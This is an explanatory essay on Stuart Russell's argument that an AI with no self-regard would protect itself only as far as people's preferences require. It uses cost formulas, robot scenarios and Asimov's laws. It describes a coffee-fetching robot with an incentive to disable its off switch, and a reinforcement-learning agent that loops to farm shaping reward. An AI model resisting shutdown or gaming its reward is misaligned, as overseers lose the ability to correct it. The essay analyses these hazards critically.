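# Why a machine with no self-regard would still protect itself: self-protection derived from human preferences

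## The claim that a machine should protect itself for people's sake

A machine shows derived self-protection when it avoids damage to itself only because people would prefer that the damage not happen. With built-in self-preservation, a designer adds a rule or reward for staying intact to the machine's objective, independently of what people want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence, makes the case for relying on the derived kind. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he proposes machines that place no value on their own existence and observes that they might still protect themselves.

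In the book, Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it as effectively as it can. People rarely write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. Self-preservation is a hazard under this model. A robot with the fixed objective of fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its own off switch, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. Russell wants a design that removes this reason.

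### Three principles and a game

The design rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell offers the principles to guide people who build AI systems, and warns against reading them as laws for a machine to obey. Here, words such as "objective", "want" and "value" refer to whatever the machine's choices maximize, and don't imply that it has feelings.

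The book uses "preferences" broadly. Suppose a person could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life they might go on to lead, and then choose one or declare a tie. Anything that would affect the choice counts as a preference, however far in the future it lies. A dent in the household robot can count, if the person would rather not have the dent. Behaviour is only evidence of preferences. In a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Russell gave the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a computer. Lee made a move that lost the game, but that does not mean he wanted to lose. Similarly, an owner who drops a robot down the stairs has not shown a wish to see it broken.

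The assistance game gives the three principles a mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, introduced it as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in their 2016 paper of that name. A human and a robot act in the same world, step by step, and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each function the human might have and revises those probabilities as it observes what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not want the robot to take on the human's tastes. A robot that watches someone's morning routine should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. The model remains in use. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) starts from the same arrangement, in which human and robot take turns acting toward an objective that only the human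 knows at the outset.

A small example from *Human Compatible* shows how the learning works. Harriet, the human, values a paperclip at some amount between nothing and $1, and a staple at the rest of the dollar. Robbie, the robot, has no idea what that amount is. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The game has one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In it, Harriet makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and Robbie responds with 50 of each. At the upper limit, Harriet would do equally well by making two paperclips. One of each from her plus 50 of each from Robbie is worth $51 to her, however she values a paperclip. Two paperclips from her plus 90 from Robbie are worth 92 times the value of a paperclip, so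 the two totals match at 51/92 of a dollar. Robbie learns enough to choose well without learning the exact value. A robot that has to judge how much people mind scratches on its casing is in a similar position.

In the game, the condition of the robot's body is one more feature of the world, like the state of the carpet, and the human's reward function alone determines how much it counts. Damage to the robot can lower the score if people mind the damage itself, or if it leaves the robot less able to act, so that things go worse for people later. If neither is true, the damage doesn't affect the score.

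### What Russell says about self-protection

Russell calls a machine with this single objective "purely altruistic", meaning that neither its welfare nor its survival matters to it for its own sake. Such a machine might still protect itself, he writes, so that it can go on doing useful things for people, because its owner would be unhappy about paying for repairs, or because the sight of a dirty or damaged robot might mildly distress passers-by. He rules out the motive that the machine "wants to be alive".

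These reasons belong to different people, and one can apply without the others. A delivery robot with a cracked shell may deliver parcels as well as before, so its customers lose nothing, but its owner has to pay for the repair and pedestrians are slightly distressed to see the damage. The pedestrians' distress counts even though they neither own nor use the robot, because the objective includes everyone's preferences, however weak.

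Russell then warns designers against also building in a preference for survival, which he argues would give the robot a further motive that does not fully match what is good for people. He gives no derivation at that point, but one can be built from his note on animals elsewhere in the book. The note considers adding terms for animals to the machine's objective. If each term weighs only as much as people care about the animal, the machine behaves just as it would if it considered only people's preferences, which already include their concern for animals. If the terms weigh more, the machine gives animals more weight than people do. The same reasoning applies to a term for the robot's own survival. If the term only reflects people's wishes about the robot, it leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. Any weight beyond those wishes changes the robot's choices only where people would have chosen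 differently.

### Intrinsic and derived value

The argument depends on an old distinction in ethics between intrinsic and extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised 2025) introduces it with the question of why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, and that in turn may be good because it brings them pleasure. At some point the answers run out, and whatever comes last is good for its own sake, which means it has intrinsic value. The earlier links in the chain have extrinsic, or derived, value because each is good through its relation to something else that is good.

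A courier who borrows a van for a week checks the oil, because a van with a seized engine can't deliver parcels. The van has instrumental value, meaning value as a means to an end. The courier also parks away from the football pitch, because the owner is proud of the paintwork and would rather it weren't scratched, even though a scratch wouldn't delay any parcels and the owner might never find it. Unscratched paint matters to the courier only because it matters to the owner, so its value to the courier is derived, but it is not a means to anything further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says it is a mistake to treat instrumental value as the only kind of extrinsic, or derived, value. One of its examples is a medical test result that is good because it indicates health, although it does nothing to bring health about.

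The wider term also suits Russell's machine better. Continued service and avoided repair bills are clear cases of instrumental value. But a purely altruistic machine would also have a reason to stay whole if a person simply wanted it to, even if that person never learned what became of it.

The courier is an imperfect model because couriers have deposits to lose and reputations to keep, and might look after the van for those reasons alone. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell compares the assistance game with the relation between employer and employee in economics, and says the key difference is that the robot has no interests of its own. Russell's machine is therefore like a courier with nothing personal at stake, except that it looks after itself rather than a van.

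Philosophers who write about intrinsic value usually mean what is in fact good in itself, while Russell is describing what the machine's objective contains. A machine might therefore place no intrinsic value on its existence even if its existence were good in itself.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The machine values only the realization of human preferences.
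2. People prefer the machine undamaged.
3. So the machine has reason to avoid damage, exactly as far as people prefer that it should.

Premise 1 is a specification, and it assumes that engineers can meet it. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell acknowledges that work remains. He says that common agents that learn from reward signals often contain no representation of their objective, because training just shapes them to maximize the reward. He leaves open whether a beneficial machine would need an explicit model of human preferences or could simply have a structure that serves them.

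The premise also assumes that the machine has no welfare that should count alongside human preferences. Asked about this, Russell conceded that if machines had subjective experience, "we do have a real problem", and that people might then have to abandon the enterprise. His concession bears on whether anyone should build such a machine, but it doesn't affect the argument's logic, because a machine with experiences could still have an objective that mentions only people.

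Premise 2 is a claim about people, and it can be false. At best it holds other things being equal, since an owner who wants the robot intact would still rather see it crushed than see a child crushed. The premise also ignores disagreement among people. The owner of a delivery robot may treasure it while a neighbour who is sick of the noise would be glad to see it destroyed. Russell provisionally gives everyone's preferences equal weight. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, examined games in which one robot acts for several humans whose payoffs may differ widely. They warn that people may behave strategically, which makes their payoffs harder for the robot to learn. An owner could exaggerate how much a scratch would bother them in order to get a more cautious robot. All of this assumes that people have reasonably stable preferences, which Russell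 calls an idealization and adopts for the time being.

The word "exactly" in the conclusion needs qualifying, because a machine acts on its estimate of what people prefer, and its self-protection matches their concern only as well as that estimate does. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to be willing to pay $100 to avoid a certain dent or to pay nothing. If it can't learn more before it has to act, it has reason to spend up to $50 of the owner's money on avoiding the dent, which is too little in the first case and too much in the second. If the robot can easily ask the owner, asking is better. Such estimates can improve because, on Russell's account, a preference has to make a difference to some actual or possible choice. People who care about a robot's condition will pay for repairs, or bring it in from the rain.

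### How Russell's wording changed

Russell's emphasis has shifted over the years. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he made the absence of self-regard part of the first principle, which said the machine was to have no purpose of its own and no "innate desire to protect itself". In his TED talk a year later, he went further and said that the robot has no interest whatsoever in preserving its existence. *Human Compatible* adds the reasons it might protect itself anyway. In the later 80,000 Hours interview, Russell described self-protection as an obligation. He called a separate law of self-preservation, such as the Third Law that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, "strictly unnecessary", because the aim of serving human preferences already obliges the machine to keep itself in working order.

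The talk and the interview conflict if taken literally, but they are consistent if the interest Russell denied in 2017 was an intrinsic one, as the book puts it. Of the two later wordings, "obligation" fits the premises better than "might". If people prefer the machine undamaged and it pursues only their preferences, it fails at its only task when it lets itself be wrecked to nobody's benefit. However, the interview bases the obligation only on usefulness and omits the repair bill and the passers-by, so it gives a less complete account of what people could lose.

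The coffee robot's self-preservation is also derived, but from a fixed goal that doesn't change when people change their minds. A purely altruistic machine has a reason to survive only while its survival serves people's preferences. Russell's argument that such a machine would let people switch it off relies on the same dependence.

The premises do not settle how strong this self-protection is. They imply that a robot vacuum cleaner and a surgical robot with a long waiting list should both avoid falling down the stairs, but not how much effort each should make. They also do not set limits on it, such as what the machine may do to a person who is about to damage it, or what it should do when its owner wants to send it into a fire. The stability of this self-protection depends partly on how much people care about the particular machine, a preference that the machine's own conduct can change.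 In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell counts it an open problem to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

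## How much a machine is worth protecting

When a machine avoids damage only for people's sake, its reason for doing so is as strong as the loss that the damage would cause them. The owner of a broken machine can repair it or replace it, and either way people go without its service for a while. The owner does best to choose whichever option costs less after counting the missed service. Any distress at the damage comes on top. The loss to people is therefore

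L = min(R + m, P + n) + D

where R is the repair bill and m is the value of the service people miss during the repair. P is the price of an equally good replacement, n is the value of the service people miss until it arrives, and D is distress. If the machine is beyond repair, only the replacement option is left.

Precautions cost people something too, such as a slower journey or a later delivery. A precaution that costs people c and lowers the chance of damage from p to q is worth taking when

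c < (p − q) × L

Neither formula has a term for what the machine's survival is worth to the machine.

Judge Learned Hand used a similar comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge that broke loose and sank. He made the owner's duty of care depend on how likely the barge was to break away, how serious the resulting injury would be, and how burdensome adequate precautions would be. The formula here uses the drop in probability because most precautions reduce a risk without removing it.

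A designer can skip the calculation by giving the machine one fixed penalty for risky moves, but the right penalty depends on the stakes. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) compared fixed penalties with separate predictions of outcomes on damaged robots, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1. A well-chosen fixed penalty recovered much of the benefit of separate predictions, but the best penalty changed with the amount of risk the mission allowed. At the strictest risk limit, separate predictions let the robots keep more of their missions than any penalty tested.

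### A robot on the stairs

In an illustrative example, a household robot provides a family with service worth $30 a day. If a bad fall damages the robot, the repair costs $800 and takes six days, so the loss is $980. If the fall destroys it, an equally good replacement costs $5,900 and takes ten days to arrive, so the loss is $6,200. The damage upsets nobody, so D is zero.

The robot is carrying laundry and finds toys on the main staircase, where it would have a 2% chance of a repairable fall. The back stairs cut the chance to 0.5% but take longer, which costs the owner $1. At $980 per fall, the drop of 1.5 percentage points saves the owner an expected $14.70, so the robot takes the back stairs. It would not take a detour that cost the owner $20 for the same reduction in risk.

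Then the robot sees a child under a wobbling bookcase. The child faces a 1% risk of an injury valued at $200,000, and the robot can remove the risk by putting itself in the way. The expected harm to the child is $2,000. That is more than the $980 loss from repairable damage, so the robot would accept that damage even if it were certain. It is less than the $6,200 loss from destruction, so the robot would accept certain destruction only if the risk to the child exceeded 3.1%. If stepping in carried only a 20% chance of destroying the robot, the expected loss would be $1,240, and it would step in.

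### Whether the robot is right about the child

Many people would be appalled by a robot that holds back to save its owner $6,200. Whether the formula really implies this depends on the $200,000 figure and what it leaves out.

Regulators have to compare injuries with money when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In the United States, they usually start from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* gives the example of a person who would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying that year by one in 10,000. For that person, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts used the victim's expected earnings instead. Many people thought this was too low, since people don't value family and friends mainly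 for what they earn.

Most of the evidence now comes from wages. Economists estimate how much extra employers must pay workers to take riskier jobs, holding other features of the job constant. For its 2013 figure, USDOT averaged the estimates from nine of the fifteen wage studies it had identified, and left out two of the others because they were implausibly high. With later adjustments for prices and incomes, USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

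For injuries, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, takes a fraction of that value. The fractions in FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) are 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.047 for a moderate one and 0.105 for a serious one. Applied to $14.2 million, they give the household robot these thresholds:

| Injury to the child | Value | Risk above which the robot accepts a $980 repair | Risk above which it accepts destruction |
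|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $42,600 | 2.3% | 14.6% |
| The example | $200,000 | 0.49% | 3.1% |
| Moderate | $667,400 | 0.15% | 0.93% |
| Serious | $1,491,000 | 0.07% | 0.42% |
| Fatal | $14,200,000 | 0.007% | 0.04% |

The injury in the example therefore lies between minor and moderate. If the bookcase threatened a moderate injury, the same 1% risk would come to $6,674, and the robot would let itself be crushed. FMCSA also adds medical bills, lost productivity and other economic costs to these amounts, and including them would lower every threshold a little further.

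The table is based on the assumption that a risk ten times as large is worth ten times as much to avoid. USDOT makes that assumption only for small risks, and its examples go up to five in 10,000. The threshold for a fatal injury, about four in 10,000, is within that range, but the 14.6% threshold for a minor injury is far above it and therefore less reliable.

People may also care more about protecting children than adults. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, set the value per statistical life for children at twice the adult value in its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024). The trade newsletter Product Safety Letter reported that the underlying studies put the ratio between 1.2 and 3. *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (Robinson, Raich and colleagues, 2019) reviewed this literature,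 and Robinson later told the commission that the ratio was uncertain.

In February 2026 the commission abandoned the policy. CPSC's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) objects that the evidence came from only four studies, which asked unrepresentative groups, such as parents in Milan and Orlando, about hypothetical choices. It also objects that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday. These objections are good reasons to distrust the exact ratio, but they don't show that people care equally about children and adults.

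The ratio matters less than one might expect. Doubling the $200,000 lowers the threshold for destruction to 1.55%. Tripling it raises the expected cost of the 1% risk to $6,000, which is still $200 less than the robot's destruction would cost.

The robot's verdict in the example is probably wrong, because the figures omit something people care about. The $200,000 covers only the injury. If nothing else counted, the verdict would have some support, since parents drive their children to parties and let them climb trees, and few would pay $6,200 each time to remove a 1% chance of a bad sprain. But people also have preferences about how a robot behaves around children, and most would hate to own one that watched the bookcase wobble and stayed where it was. They would feel this whether or not the bookcase fell, so the robot should count this preference in full and not multiply it by 1%. If the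 family and everyone else who minds would together pay more than $4,200 not to have the robot stand by, it should sacrifice itself. They seem likely to pay that much if the family can afford the robot.

The price lists that engineers use can have the same omission. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that scores delivery robots by their economic costs and earnings, prices a sidewalk robot at $8,000 and an incident that leaves a pedestrian uninjured at $380. A planner that used only those two prices would allow up to 21 such incidents to save one robot. Pedestrians would surely object, but the $380 is an economic cost and isn't meant to measure how much people dislike being hit by a robot.

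Someone might reply that no sum of money should ever count against a child's safety. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe mathematics that would allow this by giving one consideration strict priority over another, so that no amount of the lesser one outweighs any amount of the greater. They use it to rank an instruction to shut down above the robot's other tasks.

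Strict priority for children's safety would give the right answer at the bookcase, but it handles tiny risks badly. The robot would have to let itself be destroyed to spare a child a one-in-a-billion chance of a grazed knee. It could hardly carry laundry through a house with a child in it, because every trip poses some risk. Giving injuries a very large but finite weight avoids both results, and it fits how parents behave better than an infinite weight does.

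### The replacement cap

When people can buy an equally good machine, their loss, leaving distress aside, is at most the price of that machine plus the service they miss until it arrives. This limit is the replacement cap. If the household robot needed $9,000 of repairs, the loss would still be $6,200, because the family would buy another one. The New Mexico jury instruction *14-1510. "Amount of damage"; defined* (NMOneSource, 1992) applies the same limit to damaged property, valuing it at its replacement cost if repair would cost more.

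An equally good replacement for a four-year-old robot is another four-year-old robot. If the shops sell only new ones, the family gets several extra years of use, and the part of the price that pays for those years is not a loss.

The family misses only ten days of service, worth $300 at $30 a day, because the new robot does the work from the day it arrives. The old robot would have done $54,750 of work over five more years, but adding that to the purchase price would count the same service twice, since future service is what the family is paying for.

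Health economists argue over a similar question when they estimate what illness costs in lost work. The human capital approach counts all the output a worker would have produced. The friction cost approach counts only the output lost before the employer finds a replacement, which takes 16.4 weeks according to *Burden of Disease of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025). The two approaches can give very different results. *Costs of shoulder pain and resource use in primary health care* cites a comparison by Koopmanschap and colleagues for 1988, in which the friction cost estimate for deaths was 1.9% of the human capital estimate.

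The friction approach assumes that someone is available to take over the job. It also counts the employer's loss from a death but not the dead person's, so it would be a terrible measure of what a life is worth. Neither problem arises for a purely altruistic machine with a substitute in the warehouse. The machine places no intrinsic value on its own future, so once people have their service back, the only loss that could remain is the distress of anyone attached to that particular machine.

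Going without a machine until it is replaced can still cost more than the machine is worth. *J&D Towing, LLC v. American Alternative Insurance Corporation*, Willett's 2016 opinion for the Texas Supreme Court, describes a towing firm that lost its only truck, worth $19,500, in a collision. The firm bought another about ten weeks later, after the other driver's insurer had paid out, and a jury valued the firm's loss of use at $28,000.

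The insurer argued that the owner of a destroyed vehicle could claim only the vehicle's value. Some courts had defended that rule by assuming an owner could buy a replacement immediately. The Texas court rejected the rule and also allowed compensation for loss of use, but only for the time reasonably needed to find a replacement. By this measure, the truck's destruction cost $47,500, more than twice what the truck was worth.

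Renting a substitute can shorten the time the family goes without a robot. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3903M. Loss of Use of Personal Property (Economic Damage)* (2025), a California jury instruction, measures loss of use by the reasonable cost of renting a similar item until the owner can repair or replace the original. If the family could rent a robot for $20 a day, ten days without its own would cost $200 instead of $300.

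### A machine with no substitute

Suppose the same model of robot runs the only blood-testing equipment at a remote clinic. A replacement still costs $5,900, but takes 30 days to arrive and be set up. Each day without it costs patients $4,000 in delayed treatment and long journeys. Losing the robot would therefore cost $125,900, about twenty times the loss to the family. This robot would accept its own destruction to protect the same child from the same $200,000 injury only if the risk to the child were at least about 63%.

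If the robot is no longer made, the price of a replacement no longer limits how much it is worth protecting. If the clinic would need a year to find another way of working, the missed service comes to $1.46 million, and the robot would not sacrifice itself even to prevent an injury of that kind that was certain to happen. Its own existence still carries no weight in the sum, though the refusal sounds monstrous if one pictures a machine choosing itself over a child. The child's injury is weighed against a year of harm to patients, some of whom may also be children. A doctor who protected the clinic's only ventilator because patients needed it would be reasoning in the same way.

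The conclusion depends on the accuracy of the $4,000-a-day figure. The US Department of Transportation faces a similar problem when a bridge or road might close. Its guidance for transport grant applicants (USDOT, 2024) counts what users lose when they have to take detours or wait, plus the cost of emergency repairs. Some of the clinic's patients will likewise travel to another town, and after a few weeks the clinic may send its samples away by van, so the daily loss will probably fall over time. A robot that assumed the first day's loss would continue all year would protect itself too much.

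USDOT also tells applicants to multiply the losses from a disaster by the probability that it will happen in a given year. For the clinic, this supports buying a spare. If the robot has a 5% chance of breaking down beyond repair in any year, missed service costs patients an average of $6,000 a year. A spare that could take over immediately would save nearly all of that and pay for itself in about a year. A purely altruistic machine would have reason to recommend the spare, even though having one would make the machine itself far easier to sacrifice.

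### When people disagree about the machine

So far everyone has wanted the machine intact, but some people may want it gone. Suppose the family's robot works noisily in the garden, and each of 20 neighbours would pay $100 to be rid of it for good. If the robot were destroyed and never replaced, the neighbours' relief would be worth $2,000. Subtracting this from the family's $6,200 loss leaves a net loss of $4,200. With 80 such neighbours, the relief would be worth $8,000, and people as a whole would be $1,800 better off without the robot.

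In practice the family would probably buy another one. If the new robot were just as noisy, the neighbours would gain only ten quiet days, so almost all of the $6,200 would remain. The machine's value to people can be negative only if losing it would make a real difference, for example because the owner would give up on robots or buy a quieter one.

Even when the sum is negative, the robot should not simply destroy itself, because that is rarely the cheapest way to stop the nuisance it causes. A negative loss gives the robot no reason to take precautions and, taken alone, would even give it a reason to seek damage. But the robot could instead work more slowly and quietly, stay indoors in the evening, or suggest that the family sell it to someone with a larger garden. Any of these would give the neighbours most of what they want without costing the family $6,200.

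Counting only the owner's preferences can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the family has insured the robot for $7,000 and would be glad to see it wrecked because they would gain $800. The insurer would lose $7,000, and its other customers or shareholders would bear the cost. The total loss would still be $6,200, so the robot should keep protecting itself.

Some preferences may not deserve any weight. In *How to make AI that works, for us*, an article for BBC Science Focus, Russell asks whether machines should ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice. A neighbour who can't sleep through the noise has a different complaint from one who would enjoy watching the family lose an expensive possession. If the robot counted spite at full strength, neighbours who were resentful enough could make it careless with its own body. Neighbours may also exaggerate, so it is safer to estimate the $100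 each from what they do, such as paying for double glazing, than to rely on a figure they announce.

Dollar amounts also give the rich more influence. A wealthy owner might pay $5,000 to avoid an inconvenience that a poor neighbour would pay $50 to avoid, even if it bothers them equally. Russell's provisional rule of treating everyone equally would require the machine to correct for this. USDOT avoids the problem when valuing the prevention of a death by using one national value regardless of income.

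The value of the service lost when a robot is destroyed also depends on whether the robot treats everyone equally. In the BBC Science Focus article, Russell imagines a hungry owner who comes home and asks for dinner, but the robot says it is leaving to help people in Somalia who need it more. If a robot were free to do that, strangers could lose far more than the owner if it were destroyed, and it would have a correspondingly stronger reason to protect itself.

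### When the machine is unsure

When a machine has to act on an average of the possible losses, as with the dent the owner might or might not mind, that average can be far from the most likely loss. Suppose an injury from the bookcase has a 90% chance of being minor and a 10% chance of being serious. On the official values, the average is about $187,000, close to the figure in the example, and the serious injury accounts for roughly four-fifths of it. A robot that planned for the most likely injury would use the value for a minor one, $42,600, and hold back far too often.

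Similar arithmetic shows how much it is worth to ask the owner first. Suppose a shortcut would save the owner $40 but has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. The robot thinks its destruction is equally likely to cost the owner $6,200 or only $1,000, perhaps because the family was about to give it away. The average is $3,600, so the expected loss is $36, and taking the shortcut without asking gains the owner $4 on average. If the robot asks first, it can skip the shortcut when the answer is $6,200 and take it when the answer is $1,000, which gains the owner $30 in the second case and $15 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it costs the owner less than $11 in time and annoyance.

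A robot that stored only the average would assign no value to asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result, that a robot will stay under the supervision of a person who sometimes chooses badly only if the robot explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than just a single best guess.

A robot can't always learn how much it is worth protecting by asking people, because they may have no settled answer. An owner might be unable to say whether a 1% risk to a child is better or worse than losing a robot that a disabled grandparent depends on. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone forced to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently on different occasions, and so look irrational to a robot that assumes one fixed ranking. The robot might then treat the changing answers as mistakes and average them out, even though the person has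 no fixed way to weigh one option against the other.

The probabilities in the formula are also uncertain, and learning them can damage the machine. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, trying every hazard four times caused roughly 16 to 18 falls per robot. For the household robot, at $980 a fall, that would cost more than $15,000, over twice the cost of replacing it. Two carefully chosen test movements ranked the hazards about as well and caused fewer than 0.1 falls per robot.

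## A built-in rule of self-preservation compared with a derived one

A designer could avoid the need for these estimates by giving the robot a rule to stay intact. The best-known rule of this kind is Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law.

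In a recording played in the podcast episode *The Laws Of Robotics* (Bartneck, 2021), Asimov explains the Third Law by saying that a robot must protect itself because "it's an expensive piece of equipment", but must "cheerfully go into self-destruction" to follow an order or save a life. Although the rule is built in, its justification is derived from people's wish to protect expensive equipment. The law itself doesn't mention price, so a robot that followed it to the letter would guard a worthless body as carefully as an expensive one.

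In a 1981 guest commentary in the home-computer magazine *Compute!*, Asimov argued that his laws of robotics already apply to every tool people use. A tool should be safe, do its job, and stay in one piece unless the job or someone's safety requires its destruction. A fuse, for example, melts to save the wiring. He had made a similar point earlier. Inside Science quotes him as saying in 1980 that engineers should build a robot to safety standards, like any other machine.

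On this reading, the Third Law is a durability standard that a maker adopts for the customer's benefit. The maker of a hammer has to decide in the factory how strong the handle will be, but a robot can decide in each situation how much effort to put into protecting itself. Two of Asimov's stories show how badly a fixed rule can guide that decision.

### The robot that ran in circles

"Runaround" (1942) was the first story to set out all three laws. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. Donovan casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, without mentioning that two lives depend on it. Speedy costs as much as a battleship, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law.

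As Speedy approaches a danger near the pool, its tendency to protect itself grows until it exactly balances the weak order, and the robot circles the pool at that distance. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) compares its position to that of Buridan's ass, the hypothetical donkey that starves between two equally attractive meals. Powell finally breaks the deadlock by putting his own life in danger, which triggers the First Law.

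In the story, the laws behave more like forces of varying strength than a strict ranking. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have walked straight into the danger, because orders come before self-protection. Instead, the order and the rule of self-protection both act on Speedy at every step, and neither force depends on whether Speedy ever brings back any selenium.

A machine with derived self-protection would compare whole courses of action. Circling exposes the robot to some danger and delivers nothing, so it is worse than going home. Suppose Speedy would cost $100 million to replace and has a 10% chance of being destroyed at the pool, so the expected loss is $10 million. If the selenium will save two lives, worth $28.4 million at the official US value, Speedy should fetch it. If the errand is routine and the selenium is worth $1 million, Speedy should turn back.

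Speedy doesn't know whether lives depend on its errand. If it puts the chance at 10%, the selenium is worth $3.74 million on average, too little to justify the risk. As with the household robot's shortcut, it does better to ask first if the delay costs less than $1.84 million. Using a safer pool would be better still, and the engineers eventually get their selenium that way.

With a derived rule, the makers would also have had no reason to strengthen the robot's self-protection. The robot is as expensive as a battleship, but losing it would already count as a loss to people, and the robot can weigh that loss against what they need the selenium for.

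### The robot that strangers could take apart

In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), the Third Law gives way too easily to human orders. A robot called Andrew is walking to a library when two young men stop it, order it about for fun and discuss taking it apart. If they tell it firmly enough not to resist, it will have to let them. A human friend arrives before they can do it.

Clarke confirms that this follows from the laws. The Second Law appears to require a robot to let people dismantle it, and even to dismantle itself on request. It may ask for clarification, and it may refuse if obeying would harm a human being, but it may not refuse because it is expensive. A court has already declared Andrew free by this point in the story, so no owner would lose any property. A robot with an owner would be just as helpless, and the owner would bear the loss.

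Asimov tried several remedies. In the recording, he limits the Second Law to orders from "qualified personnel", which would stop the two young men but not a bored technician. In "The Bicentennial Man", legislators restrict people's right to give orders that harm a robot. Clarke reports that in the later novels the Third Law is stronger on worlds other than Earth, where a robot would question an order to destroy itself and expect a good reason. Each change restores some of the concern for people's losses that the ranking had removed.

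A purely altruistic machine would treat the order as evidence of what the two young men want, and would weigh that alongside what everyone else wants. The household robot would compare their few minutes of amusement with the $6,200 its family would lose, and decline. If the same strangers told it to wade into a canal and pull out a drowning child, it would obey. It would not need a rule about whether orders rank above self-protection, because the child's life is worth far more than the robot, which is worth far more than the strangers' amusement.

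The main attraction of the Second Law is arguably that people can predict what the robot will do. A robot that weighs each order is harder to predict and may weigh the order wrongly, which is a serious drawback, especially when a bystander has seen a danger that the robot has missed and there is no time to explain. But people can value predictability too, so a machine that serves their preferences should usually follow a harmless order from a stranger. It needs to resist only when the order would plainly harm people much more than it helps them.

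### Small risks and partial losses

In a note in *Human Compatible*, Russell points out that Asimov's laws leave out probability, so they don't settle whether a robot may expose a person to a tiny chance of harm. He adds that Asimov wrote them to produce interesting plots rather than to guide engineers.

The Third Law has the same gap. Almost everything a robot does carries some risk to its body, so a robot that took the law literally would stay on its charger until someone gave it an order. Clarke describes one case that Asimov did settle, in which a robot that knows it can't save someone doesn't destroy itself trying, because the First Law no longer applies and the Third Law takes over. That works if the robot is certain, but the wording gives no clear answer if it has a 1% chance of saving the person. The answer is easy for the household robot, because a 1% chance of saving a life is worth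 $142,000 at the official value.

Clarke also notes that a robot would need to understand the concept of its own existence before it could protect itself. If a lorry crushes a robot and its owner loads last night's backup into a new body, it isn't obvious whether the robot still exists, but the designer of a built-in rule has to decide. A machine with derived self-protection needs to know only what people would lose in the accident, which is the price of the body, a day of memories and some time without service. The same approach covers a dent, which can upset an owner without threatening the robot's existence.

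### A bonus for surviving

An engineer today would be more likely to write self-preservation as a number than as a law. The additional incentive that Russell warned about could then hurt people. Suppose a machine maximizes the value of its actions to people plus a bonus of 500 times its chance of surviving. The value to people already includes everything they would lose if the machine were destroyed.

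| Option | Value to people | Chance of survival | Bonus | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.9 | 450 | 550 |
| B | 80 | 1.0 | 500 | 580 |

The machine chooses B, and people lose 20. Without the bonus it would have chosen A.

In general, suppose A is better for people and B is safer for the machine. Write v for the value to people, s for the chance of survival and b for the size of the bonus. The machine wrongly chooses B when

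b × (s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>) > v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>

Here the gap in survival is 0.1 and the gap in value is 20, so any bonus above 200 leads to the wrong choice, while a smaller one doesn't change the decision. No bonus can improve the choices of a machine that already does what is best for people.

The same inequality limits the damage the bonus can do. A machine with a bonus of 500 will never give up more than 50 units of people's value to raise its chance of survival by 0.1. A very small bonus is therefore nearly harmless in any one decision, although the losses can add up over thousands of decisions.

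A small bonus can also add up. If a designer gives the machine 1 point for every day it stays intact, it can earn 1,825 points over five years. Even a machine with only 201 days of work left would have enough at stake to choose B, if it counted future points in full.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The hazard is familiar from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers often speed up learning by adding small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and added a reward for making progress. The program learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) cites their work as an early case in which shaping unpredictably changed the best policy, or rule for what to do in every situation.

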